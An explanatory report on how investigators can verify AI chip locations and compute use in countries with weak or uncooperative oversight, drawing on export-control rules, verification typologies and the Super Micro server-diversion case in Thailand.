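# Verifying AI development and compute use in states with weak oversight or cooperation

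## What has to be checked, and why the host state is often not asked

Verification means checking whether someone has followed a rule, without relying on their word. Few rules govern artificial intelligence so far, but some already apply across borders. US export controls require companies to get a license before sending the most powerful AI chips to certain countries, buyers or uses. AI chips are processors, such as Nvidia's GPUs, whose design suits the calculations that AI systems need. The European Union imposes duties on companies that supply large AI models to its market. Researchers have also proposed international agreements to limit compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. A regulator enforcing any of these rules will eventually need information about a building in another country.

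The host state is the country where the chips, servers or AI work are located. It is the obvious one to ask for evidence, because its police can enter the building and its courts can demand the records. But asking does not work when the state cannot enforce its own rules, will not cooperate with outside investigators, or has no functioning government. Such a state is a weak-oversight jurisdiction, and investigators of AI work there need evidence that does not pass through its officials.

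### Four questions

Checking for AI work in a country involves four questions: whether the country has AI chips, at what address they are, who uses them, and what system those users build or run. Purchase and shipping records can help show whether the chips arrived, but not where they went after the port. To link a chip to an address, an investigator needs a permit, a satellite image or a signal from the chip itself. Customer contracts and payment records can identify the users. It is harder to determine what system they build or run, because the only evidence is activity on the chips, recorded in logs for instance, or what leaves the building, such as a research paper or an online service.

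Evidence can be good on one question, such as who owns AI chips, and poor on another, such as where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them, but could place only 15% in an identified facility. The gap overstates how hard chips are to find, because Epoch looked only for sites large enough to confirm from public sources. Still, a company's accounts can establish that it owns 100,000 chips without showing which building holds them.

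Knowing a chip's address does not establish who is using it either. Companies rent out chips over a network, which is known as remote access. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), many machines in its dataset are open to customers through cloud services, and some belong to owners headquartered in another country. A developer whose country is barred from buying a chip can therefore use one lawfully installed elsewhere.

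Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data-center power went to work other than AI. A list of every large data center in a country would therefore mostly contain buildings without AI chips. Inspectors who gained access to a site would still have to establish whether it had AI chips and what they were doing, since the same chips can train a new system or run a finished one.

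A lack of public evidence that a data center is used for AI does not show that it isn't. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, built an inventory of 9,946 data centers from public documents. They examined 451 candidates for AI use, found sufficient site-specific evidence for 181, and left the rest unresolved rather than counting them as ordinary data centers. That is also the right default for an investigator, especially in a country where nobody publishes permits.

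### Three kinds of host state

An *unable* state has a government that might well help but lacks the staff, laws or control over its territory to do so. Investigators can often work there with permission, but they have no one local who can compel a company to answer. An *unwilling* state has working police, courts and company registers but denies investigators access to them. It may also hide evidence and pressure witnesses. A state *without a functioning government* may have no ministry to write to, or two rival ones. The state isn't organizing any concealment, but investigators have no one who can lawfully consent to a search.

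No agreed list sorts countries into these kinds, partly because a country's place on it would depend on who is asking and about what. A government that shares files with Moscow may refuse Washington, or the reverse, and a customs service that is good at finding drugs may not know how to audit a data center. A government that published such a list would also insult states whose help it might need later.

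The closest thing to an official list of states with weak oversight that affects AI chips is Country Group D:5 in the US export rules, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, takes the group's membership from the State Department. BIS added South Sudan to match State's embargo list, with a restrictive policy on license applications (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2018). It later added Nicaragua, also to match State's list and not because of weak policing. The background it gave included the Ortega government's support for Russia over the invasion of Ukraine.

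Group D:5, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, lists Libya and South Sudan alongside Russia, China and North Korea, though an investigator would need quite different evidence in Libya than in China. The group also leaves out friendly countries, whatever their capacity for oversight. Malaysia, where Xie and colleagues project an eightfold rise in electricity demand from AI data centers between 2024 and 2030, is not in any part of Group D. D:5 is a reasonable guide to which governments the United States distrusts, but it does not measure what a host state can see or will share.

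### Asking through official channels

Mutual legal assistance is the formal procedure by which one state asks another to collect evidence and hand it over. Suppose a prosecutor wants the customer records of a data center abroad. She writes a request that sets out the facts, the offense and its penalty, the data she wants and who holds it. Her own central authority, usually a ministry of justice, checks the request, arranges a translation, and sends it to the host state's central authority or, under some treaties, directly to a court or prosecutor there. Officials in the host state check the request against their own law and give it to a local prosecutor, who applies for a court order. Police then collect the records, someone compares them with the request, and the records go back through the same offices. An incomplete request may have to go through the process again.

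That sequence comes from the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *T-CY assessment report* (2014). The committee represents the parties to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, and it drew on replies from 36 parties and three observer states. It concluded that response times of six to 24 months "appear to be the norm" and that investigators abandon many requests and the related investigations. The evidence is weaker than "norm" suggests. Most states kept no statistics, and ten of them named delays of that length. But these countries had joined, or were observing, a treaty about this kind of cooperation, so states with weak oversight are unlikely to answer faster.

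Faster channels have appeared since. *Mutual Legal Assistance & Other Mechanisms for Accessing Extraterritorially Located Data* (Osula, 2015) describes an EU order that gives another member state 90 days to carry out an investigative measure. The policy institute Chatham House describes newer EU rules, due to apply from 2026, that require service providers to hand over data within ten days of an order. It also describes the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which 71 states and the EU signed in October 2025 and which was not yet in force when the institute wrote. These channels help governments that have agreed to help each other, so they don't solve the problem of a host state that won't cooperate.

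The procedure fits AI cases badly in two ways, even when the host state is willing to help. Its powers are meant for specific criminal investigations, so a regulator who only wants to check compliance may have no case on which to base a request. And several states, including Germany, Japan and Switzerland, told the committee that they apply dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime under their own law too. If the host state has no law against training a model above some compute limit, or against reselling a chip that the United States restricts, the request can fail for that reason alone.

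Investigators have further reasons to stay away:

- **Delay.** A customer can end a cloud contract in a day, and six states told the committee that data had gone by the time someone acted on a request.
- **Tip-offs.** Most internet providers, by the committee's account, had policies of telling customers when someone asked for their data. Every ministry clerk who handles the file is another possible leak.
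- **Bad evidence.** An official in the data center's pay can lose a record or alter it, and police who beat a statement out of an engineer produce something that a court elsewhere ought to throw out. The committee's survey did not cover this, but it follows from what makes some jurisdictions weak in the first place.
- **Nobody to ask.** Bulgaria, Estonia and Slovenia reported outright refusals or no reply from some countries. Others could not work out which foreign authority was competent, and in a state without a government there may be none.

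Police often call a colleague abroad instead of making a formal request. The committee estimated that there are between 10 and 50 of these informal contacts for every formal request. But courts often cannot use the information police get this way. Australia told the committee that only material from a formal request counts as evidence in its courts.

That is one reason to ask the host state anyway, and perhaps the most practical. Another is that only its authorities can lawfully search premises or compel a witness to speak, and a data-center manager's testimony about who rented the racks may be more useful than any satellite image. A third is that acting without the host state's consent may be illegal. Some investigators enter foreign servers remotely without consent, but Chatham House notes that some states and scholars consider this a breach of international law, that a court may refuse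 the evidence, and that a government may not want to reveal how it got in. How much this matters depends on what the evidence is for, since a prosecutor needs admissible proof, while an export official deciding on a license can act with less certainty.

### Making rules and enforcing them

International law distinguishes between the power to make rules about conduct and the power to enforce them in a given place. A state can often make rules about events abroad, but it may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless that state consents or a rule of international law permits it. Osula traces this limit to the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1927 judgment in the *Lotus* case, which followed a collision on the high seas between a French and a Turkish ship. The court allowed Turkey to prosecute the French officer of the watch for his conduct aboard the French ship once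 he was in Turkey, but under the same judgment Turkey could not have sent police to France to arrest him.

The EU AI Act takes the same approach. It covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model, a large model that others build applications on, on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A provider outside the EU must keep technical documentation and appoint a representative inside the EU who answers to the authorities. For AI systems more broadly, *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes the Act's Recital 22, which extends the law to providers and deployers in third countries when they intend the system's output to be used in the EU, partly to prevent circumvention.

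To enforce the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, fine a company and press it to withdraw a model from the EU market, but it cannot send inspectors into a data center in a country that refuses them. The Act therefore constrains a provider in proportion to what it stands to lose in Europe, which is a great deal for a large American laboratory. The Act's duties have little practical force for a group that trains a model in a weak-oversight jurisdiction, sells nothing in Europe and appoints no representative, and the Commission may not even learn that the model exists.

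Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a state that can exercise jurisdiction over physical machines on its own soil is better placed to impose rules on AI than one that cannot, because other states may contest laws that reach servers abroad.

### Could AI development move offshore?

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, thinks that AI firms will move offshore as finance did. His example is a company barred at home from using an AI model to flood a neighbor's election with false stories. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data center in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. Each step is legal, or nearly so, in the country where it takes place. He adds that shipowners register huge, easily tracked vessels in Panama and Liberia to escape stricter rules, and that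 software owners should find this easier because software has no physical bulk.

*The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a 2026 article by Tshilidzi Marwala for the United Nations University, also warns that developers may move to places with fewer rules, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes international harmonization partly to prevent this. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has given the same warning while arguing against compliance requirements, which gives it an interest in being believed. Neither Nussbaum nor Marwala names a developer that has moved its training to escape regulation.

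Whether AI companies would relocate depends on what they have to move. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines sales of new crypto tokens after US regulators signaled in July 2017 that securities law could apply to them. Issuers could relocate cheaply, since a token sale needs little beyond a website and a legal entity. An AI company can change where it is registered, or whose chips it rents, about as easily. A data center is much harder to move because it needs power, cooling, capital and thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers. It is also subject to whoever controls the land it stands on, even if the company is registered in Guernsey. The comparison with shipping therefore fails for data centers, which can't come under new rules by changing registration the way a ship can by changing its flag.

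The main reply to Nussbaum is that compute is concentrated in few places. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the cloud regions (clusters of data centers that customers can choose) of six large providers in October 2023. Only 39 countries had any. Regions offering GPUs were in 30 countries, and 49 of the 101 such regions were in the United States and China. These counts don't measure how many chips each region has. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* measured performance instead and put about 75% of it in the United States and 15% in China in March 2025. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) puts over 90% of leading firms' projected capacity in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific. Based on announced plans to 2030, Xie and colleagues put 73% of capacity in the United States and 93% in the ten largest national markets.

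None of the 39 countries in the cloud census is a collapsed state. China has the most GPU regions, with 27. So for large-scale compute, the hard case is typically a capable government that refuses to help, and less often a lawless enclave like the one in Nussbaum's title.

The concentration figures have two weaknesses, though, and both support Nussbaum's argument. They come from public evidence, which is thinnest where concealment is likely. One expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed guessed that smuggled chips in China would go into private clusters, which a census of public clouds does not cover. Xie and colleagues give China only about 5% of planned capacity in 2030, which is a third of its share of measured performance in 2025. Different dates and units explain part of the difference, but an undercount may also explain part of it.

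The second weakness is that a small share of a huge total is still a lot of compute. Seven percent of the 48.5 gigawatts planned for 2030 is about 3.4 gigawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 class, so this remainder could fill some 340 sites of that size. Developers of the strongest models in 2024 used around 10^25 arithmetic operations for training. An H100 performs about 10^15 a second, and at a third of that speed 10,000 of them would need about five weeks:

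10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × ⅓) ≈ 3 × 10^6 seconds

The argument from concentration is a strong answer to the fear that the newest and largest systems will move offshore. It is much weaker for systems comparable to those of 2024. Nussbaum concedes that the best models are large, expensive and controlled by big firms, but he bases his case on models getting smaller.

### Methods that need the host state, and methods that do not

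*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten ways of detecting unauthorized data centers and training runs by whose cooperation each requires.

| Class | Methods | Who has to agree | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Nobody in the host state, or almost nobody | Underground sites, shell companies, older or locally made chips |
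| Access-dependent | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers | The host state | Hidden hardware, doctored logs, work done by an unregistered organization |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking, chip-based reporting of forbidden uses | Chip manufacturers and their governments | Altered chips or firmware, faked locations |

Most of these verification methods have precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what governments tell it about nuclear sites. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 on-site inspections each per year. Nvidia once sold graphics cards whose firmware detected cryptocurrency mining, which is the closest precedent so far for a chip that reports on its own use.

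The boundaries in the table are looser than they look, and many of the methods that supposedly need no access work better with some. Energy monitoring counts as a national technical means, yet Wasil and colleagues expect the data to come from espionage or from devices that measure activity on the grid. Whistleblowers need a safe way to reach someone, which an unwilling state can block. Wasil and colleagues' precedent for customs analysis, the US State Department's Blue Lantern program, includes post-shipment checks that take officials to the buyer's country.

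For weak-oversight jurisdictions, the hardware class is of most interest because it relies on the consent of parties other than the host state. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and ASML alone builds the lithography machines for the most advanced production. A tracking rule agreed with those firms and their governments would still cover chips that entered a country that had not agreed to it. It would not cover chips already in circulation without a tracking mechanism, which the typology lists among the main difficulties of this approach.

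Wasil and colleagues did not aim for a complete list, and their ten methods leave out some useful evidence, including published research and cloud companies' checks on who their customers are. Koopmanschap and Barten find such customer checks in two of the eight proposals they compare. The typology also covers only the development of AI, and Wasil and colleagues leave the detection of unauthorized use to later work. None of the ten methods would detect someone who downloads a finished model and runs an illegal service from rented servers abroad, because that requires no large data center or training run.

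## Thailand: checking a buyer's purchases against its data-center capacity

Purchase records are often the easiest evidence to get without the host state's cooperation, because the seller keeps a copy. When a company in Bangkok buys servers from a company in California, the California company has the order, the invoice and the declared use on file. An investigator can use these records to work out how much electricity the servers would need, then check whether the buyer had enough data-center capacity to run them. A recent US criminal case provides real numbers for this check.

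The case involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert its servers to China. Diversion means sending goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

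### The alleged scheme

According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes the indictment, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as "Company-1", to order servers from Super Micro as if for the company's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its Taiwan facilities to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, although nobody had a license to do so. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.

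The busiest weeks came just before May 13, 2025, when new US export restrictions were due to start. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a text that Liaw allegedly sent to a Company-1 executive: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May.

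As orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. When a stricter audit followed in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with "dummy" servers, which looked like Super Micro's products but did not work.

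In December 2025 BIS, the US export-control agency, sent its own officer to see the servers. Sun and another broker prepared for the visit by using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they attached to dummy servers and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded this, and the Justice Department published stills.

Prosecutors have not publicly named Company-1. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, identified it as OBON Corp., a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI program, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Bloomberg also named the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of the final customers. Alibaba denies any dealings with OBON and says its data centers have never used banned Nvidia chips. OBON's chief executive also denies involvement, according to Head Topics' *Thai-based OBON Corp.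 Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China*.

### What the guilty plea settles

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) puts his trial in March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

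Sun's plea establishes the conspiracy as far as Sun is concerned, but it does not prove every sentence of the indictment or bind anyone else. The roles of Liaw and Chang are still allegations, and so are the dollar totals. The identification of OBON as Company-1 has weaker support because it rests on anonymous sources. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, but they specifically trace only the $510 million from those few weeks in 2025 to China, a difference many news reports overlook.

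### The capacity calculation

Suppose that Bloomberg is right about OBON. Could the company have used what it bought? The calculation has two steps:

servers bought = total value ÷ price per server

power needed = servers × 8 chips × 1.3 kilowatts

A typical AI server holds eight chips. The 1.3 kilowatts is a working assumption for one chip and its share of the server's processors, memory, networking and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb for H100-class chips implies about 1 kilowatt each, but the servers in this case also held B200s, which draw more power than H100s.

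The price is harder to estimate, because the indictment covers three chip models and buyers rarely publish what they paid. Two reported deals give a range. AInauten, a news site that cites the Wall Street Journal, describes a plan to install about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia for more than $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports a sale of 2,304 chips of the same generation, Blackwell, to an Indonesian telecommunications company for about $100 million.

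| | At the Malaysian price | At the Indonesian price |
|---|---|---|
| Price per eight chips | about $556,000 | about $347,000 |
| Servers for $2.5 billion | 4,500 | 7,200 |
| Chips | 36,000 | 57,600 |
| Power needed | 47 megawatts | 75 megawatts |

Neither price fits exactly. The Malaysian figure covers a whole hardware buildout, so it probably includes equipment other than servers, and the Indonesian chips came in racks of 72. If OBON bought many older H100 servers, which cost less, the chip count would be higher. The table also leaves out the building's cooling. If cooling and electrical losses add a third, 75 megawatts becomes 100, the figure US officials use, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. How they reached it is not public.

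OBON had nothing close to this. Thairath Online, a Thai news site, found that the company registered in 2018 as a computer wholesaler with capital of 100 million baht, roughly $3 million, and that it had announced plans for Nvidia servers in a "small data center" in Bangkok. Nobody has published that site's capacity, but even a 10-megawatt site, which would be large for that description, could run only about 7,700 chips, or a fifth of the lower estimate. Uncertainty about price changes the estimate of power needed by a factor of only about two, which is too little to make the declared use plausible.

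OBON could in principle have rented space from another operator. Engadget puts the total capacity of Thailand's working AI data centers at a few hundred megawatts. If the total is 300 megawatts, OBON's servers would have used between a sixth and a third of it. Other operators and the power company would have noticed a tenant of that size.

The check would not have raised an alarm at the start. According to Gerut, Company-1 spent $99.7 million in Super Micro's 2024 fiscal year. At the prices above, that buys servers needing only two or three megawatts, which a small data center might be able to supply. The $510 million worth of servers diverted in the spring of 2025 would have needed another 10 to 15 megawatts. A seller that checks each order separately may therefore find them all plausible, so it is more useful to compare the buyer's total purchases to date with the capacity it has running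 today.

### What the check cannot show

A large enough mismatch shows that the buyer is not using the servers as declared, but not where they went. They might be in a warehouse in Bangkok, or the buyer might have resold them to a legal customer in Malaysia. The mismatch may be enough for an export official deciding whether to allow the next shipment, but a prosecutor who has to prove smuggling to China needs evidence placing a server there.

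Such evidence sometimes turns up. Thomas's *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle* describes how Bloomberg found a Blackwell rack through Chinese loan records. A company working at a Shanghai data center had pledged the machine as collateral for a $14 million loan. Bloomberg ran the serial number through a public warranty database, which identified the model and the Taiwanese manufacturer. The rack's destination was clear, but Bloomberg could not establish how it had reached China.

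The check also depends on accurate evidence of capacity. The indictment accuses Chang of helping to produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-center space. An investigator should therefore get the figure from somebody other than the buyer, such as the landlord or the electricity supplier. This is possible in Thailand, but in a state that blocks outside inquiries, investigators may have to rely on satellite images or other remote sources.

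A smuggler can pass the check by moving the servers only after an inspection. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that shell companies in Southeast Asia had set up real data centers with Nvidia servers and let the server makers' contractors inspect them, after which the servers went to China. The AI company DeepSeek was allegedly among the users there. The report rests on six unnamed sources, and Nvidia called such claims far-fetched, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. If the report is accurate, the capacity was there at the time of inspection, and only a later visit or a continuing check on the chips would have exposed the scheme.

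### Is a growth plan a red flag?

US officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed OBON's lack of data-center space. Engadget quotes Nvidia's spokesperson as replying that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". The spokesperson added that startups can borrow against their servers, which helps them secure data-center space, and that American companies follow the law as it stands.

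This argument has some merit. Power connections take a long time to arrange, so an honest company may well order its chips before its building is ready. A rule that blocked every buyer without a finished data center would have a very high false-alarm rate and would hurt new companies most. Nvidia is also right that servers make good collateral, as the loan in Shanghai shows. And the seller in this case was Super Micro, not Nvidia, and Super Micro's staff could see the orders.

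A growth plan can explain a delay, but not why a company would keep ordering while its earlier purchases sat in boxes. Company-1 went from about $100 million of purchases in one fiscal year to about $2.5 billion over two calendar years, and auditors who asked to see the servers went to warehouses. A real plan also has a site, a power contract and an opening date, all of which a seller can confirm with a few phone calls. The mismatch between purchases and data-center capacity is therefore a good reason to ask questions and hold the next shipment, but a poor reason to accuse anyone. The officials' criticism is strongest if nobody at Super Micro asked about the mismatch. If people there did ask and accepted a forged lease, they noticed the problem but failed to follow up properly.

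Nvidia lobbies for looser export rules, so it has an interest here. Its actions may also have been more cautious than its statement. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, that the investigations were leading the company to check servers more strictly.

The "friendly country" part of the argument has since become much weaker. A US rule of November 2026 requires licenses for AI chips going to Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that Thailand was the world's fifth-largest importer of AI chips relative to the size of its economy. Under a license requirement, BIS can demand proof of data-center capacity before the servers leave, when a refusal still has some effect.

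### How dummy servers pass a site visit

A visiting official usually wants to know whether the goods are at the declared address. She counts the boxes, opens some and compares serial numbers with the invoice. These steps check the packaging or the label, and someone can use a hair dryer to move a label to any box. The official also has to arrange the visit with the buyer, which gives the buyer time to prepare.

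By Gerut's account, Sun said that preparing for the August 2025 audit would require about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between hotel and warehouse. Super Micro's compliance employee was meanwhile off site, being entertained at Company-1's expense. Sun reported counting 2,107 units in three warehouses, and Liaw allegedly placed new orders within days. At the BIS visit in December, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether the officer believed him.

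A better test is to switch a server on. An inspector can pick units at random, power them up and read the serial number stored in the chip instead of the one on the sticker. She needs very few of them. If half the servers in a warehouse are dummies, five random picks will include at least one with a probability of 97%:

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97

This works only if the inspector chooses the units herself and the warehouse can supply the roughly 10 kilowatts that each server draws. Neither is certain when the buyer controls the building. It also covers only the day of the visit, though electronic location checks could in principle cover the time between visits.

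A simpler warning sign required no equipment to detect. Hundreds of servers were still boxed in a warehouse months after the company had urgently ordered them for its own use, which should have prompted further questions even if every unit had been real.

### Evidence in other smuggling cases

The purchase records raise the suspicion, but US prosecutors build their cases mostly from evidence that passes through the United States, most often payments. Payments for Company-1's servers went through banks in New York. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes Janford Realtor, a Tampa company named like a real estate business. It received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China and exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped a further 50 H200s. In a case against Greg Lui, a California reseller, prosecutors trace $176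 million in wire payments within an alleged $300 million scheme.

Comparing a buyer's purchases with the size of its business, as shown in company records, can expose a suspicious buyer much as the capacity check does. Hao Global, in Texas, bought H100 and H200 chips and shipped them abroad labeled as "adapter modules". The scheme involved exports and attempted exports of $160 million worth of chips, though the US attorney said the company had "virtually no assets or resources".

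Messages can show what the defendants knew, which shipping records cannot. In the Super Micro case, a broker allegedly sent Liaw a link to a Justice Department announcement of chip-smuggling arrests in August 2025. Liaw replied with a string of sobbing emojis and, according to the indictment, carried on. But investigators usually need a suspect's phone or a cooperating witness to read such messages.

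Investigators can also track the goods. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to be diverted. Trackers can show where servers end up, which the capacity check cannot. But this works only for shipments already under suspicion, and smugglers who repack servers in unmarked boxes, as Company-1 allegedly did, would leave behind any tracker in the original packaging. A tracker inside the server would stay with it unless the smugglers found it.

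Illegal exports through third countries are much older than AI chips. In 2006, Super Micro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and its penalties totaled about $455,000. Thailand appears again in a newer case. In *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the Justice Department alleges that three defendants sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company to ship to China.

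Dennis adds up four of the cases and gets about $974 million, but this total mixes the value of hardware with wire payments and counts only $510 million for Super Micro.

### How many chips reached China

Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, and compares their combined computing power to that of one or two leading AI supercomputers in early 2026. The estimate appears in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, her interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University.

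Feldgoise explains where estimates of this kind come from. Indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, and their sum is a minimum. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, then built statistical models of the total, including the schemes that nobody has found. The difficulty is the hidden share, which nobody can observe. In the simplest version of such a model, if known schemes moved K chips and a share h of all smuggling stays hidden,

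total = K ÷ (1 − h)

Feldgoise offers 50% and 90% as possible values of h. A value of 50% doubles the known number and 90% multiplies it by ten, so the same evidence supports totals that differ by a factor of five. The real models are more elaborate, but they also have to make an assumption about the unknown part.

If every server in OBON's alleged $2.5 billion of purchases went to China, that one buyer would account for 36,000 to 57,600 chips, or 8% to 13% of the estimated 450,000. Whether this makes the estimate more believable depends on how typical OBON is. If a few big buyers dominate the trade, investigators may already know about a large part of it.

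Official opinion has moved substantially toward the larger figures. When Bloomberg earlier reported plans for data centers in Xinjiang with 115,000 Nvidia chips, people familiar with US investigations said they knew of no network able to bring 100,000 high-end chips to one place, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*. By October 2026, Engadget reports, officials believed at least 115,000 had already reached China. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because the first was about a single location.

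Smuggling is also only part of China's supply. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips Chinese companies use remotely together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips alone supply two-fifths. If both estimates were right, smuggled chips would supply less than a tenth, though they may not count the same things.

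## China: counting a blocked inspection against the buyer

In the Thai case, a US officer was able to visit a warehouse, though it contained dummy servers. In China, according to BIS, the government went more than two years without scheduling a single visit. BIS responded in 2022 with a policy under which a buyer can lose access to American goods if a visit is blocked.

### Who has to agree to a visit

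An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign buyer to confirm that it has the exported goods and uses them as declared. A pre-license check comes before BIS decides on a license application and tests whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible use for the goods. A post-shipment verification comes after delivery, when an officer asks to see the goods. According to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, a guide for exporters, BIS can ask for a post-shipment verification even when the shipment needed no license.

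The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the process. A BIS specialist picks a shipment after searching shipping records, license files and intelligence reports, and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer then sets a date with the US embassy and the host government, makes the visit, collects evidence and recommends a rating. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavorable" means there are signs it is not. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer would not cooperate or could not be found.

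An inspection in China needs the cooperation of both the buyer and the Ministry of Commerce. The ministry can block a visit without refusing it, by leaving the request unanswered or putting off the date. It can also agree and then keep the visit short. Export Compliance Daily's *New UVL Policies Could Lead to More Entity Listings* reports that Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, said the ministry routinely "constrained" checks and sometimes gave officials only half a day. She also doubted that officials could be confident after such a visit that nobody had doctored the books. This is one former official's recollection, and she gave no count of the shortened visits. Half a day might be enough to switch on a few servers chosen at random, but not to trace a year of invoices.

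### Two periods of 60 days

On October 7, 2022, the day BIS also announced sweeping limits on sales of advanced chips to China, its head of enforcement, Matthew Axelrod, issued a memo titled "Addressing Foreign Government Prevention of End-Use Checks". Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* and Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, a law firm's analysis, set out its two steps:

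1. BIS requests a check. If the host government has prevented it for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the buyer to the Unverified List.
2. If another 60 days pass after that listing and the government still prevents the check, BIS starts the process of moving the buyer to the Entity List.

Akin Gump calculates that an unlisted company could be added to the Entity List in just over four months. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began on the day of the memo. Axelrod allowed extensions in "rare" cases where extenuating circumstances explained the government's failure.

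The Unverified List mostly adds paperwork and scrutiny. The buyer loses license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain goods without applying for a license. For goods that need no license, it must first sign a statement. According to FreightWaves' *Fifty people added to BIS Unverified List*, the statement gives a street address and the intended use and promises to cooperate with checks. The Entity List is far more severe and can cut a company off from American suppliers.

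| | Unverified List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for listing | BIS could not confirm that the buyer and its use of the goods are legitimate | Reasonable cause to believe that the buyer acts against US security or foreign policy interests, or is at significant risk of doing so |
| Effect | No license exceptions, a signed statement, more export filings | Sellers need a license, in many cases for every item under US export rules, and BIS will often refuse it |
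| Who decides on listing | BIS | A committee of several departments, by majority vote |
| Way off the list | The buyer satisfies BIS that it is legitimate | A unanimous vote of the same committee |

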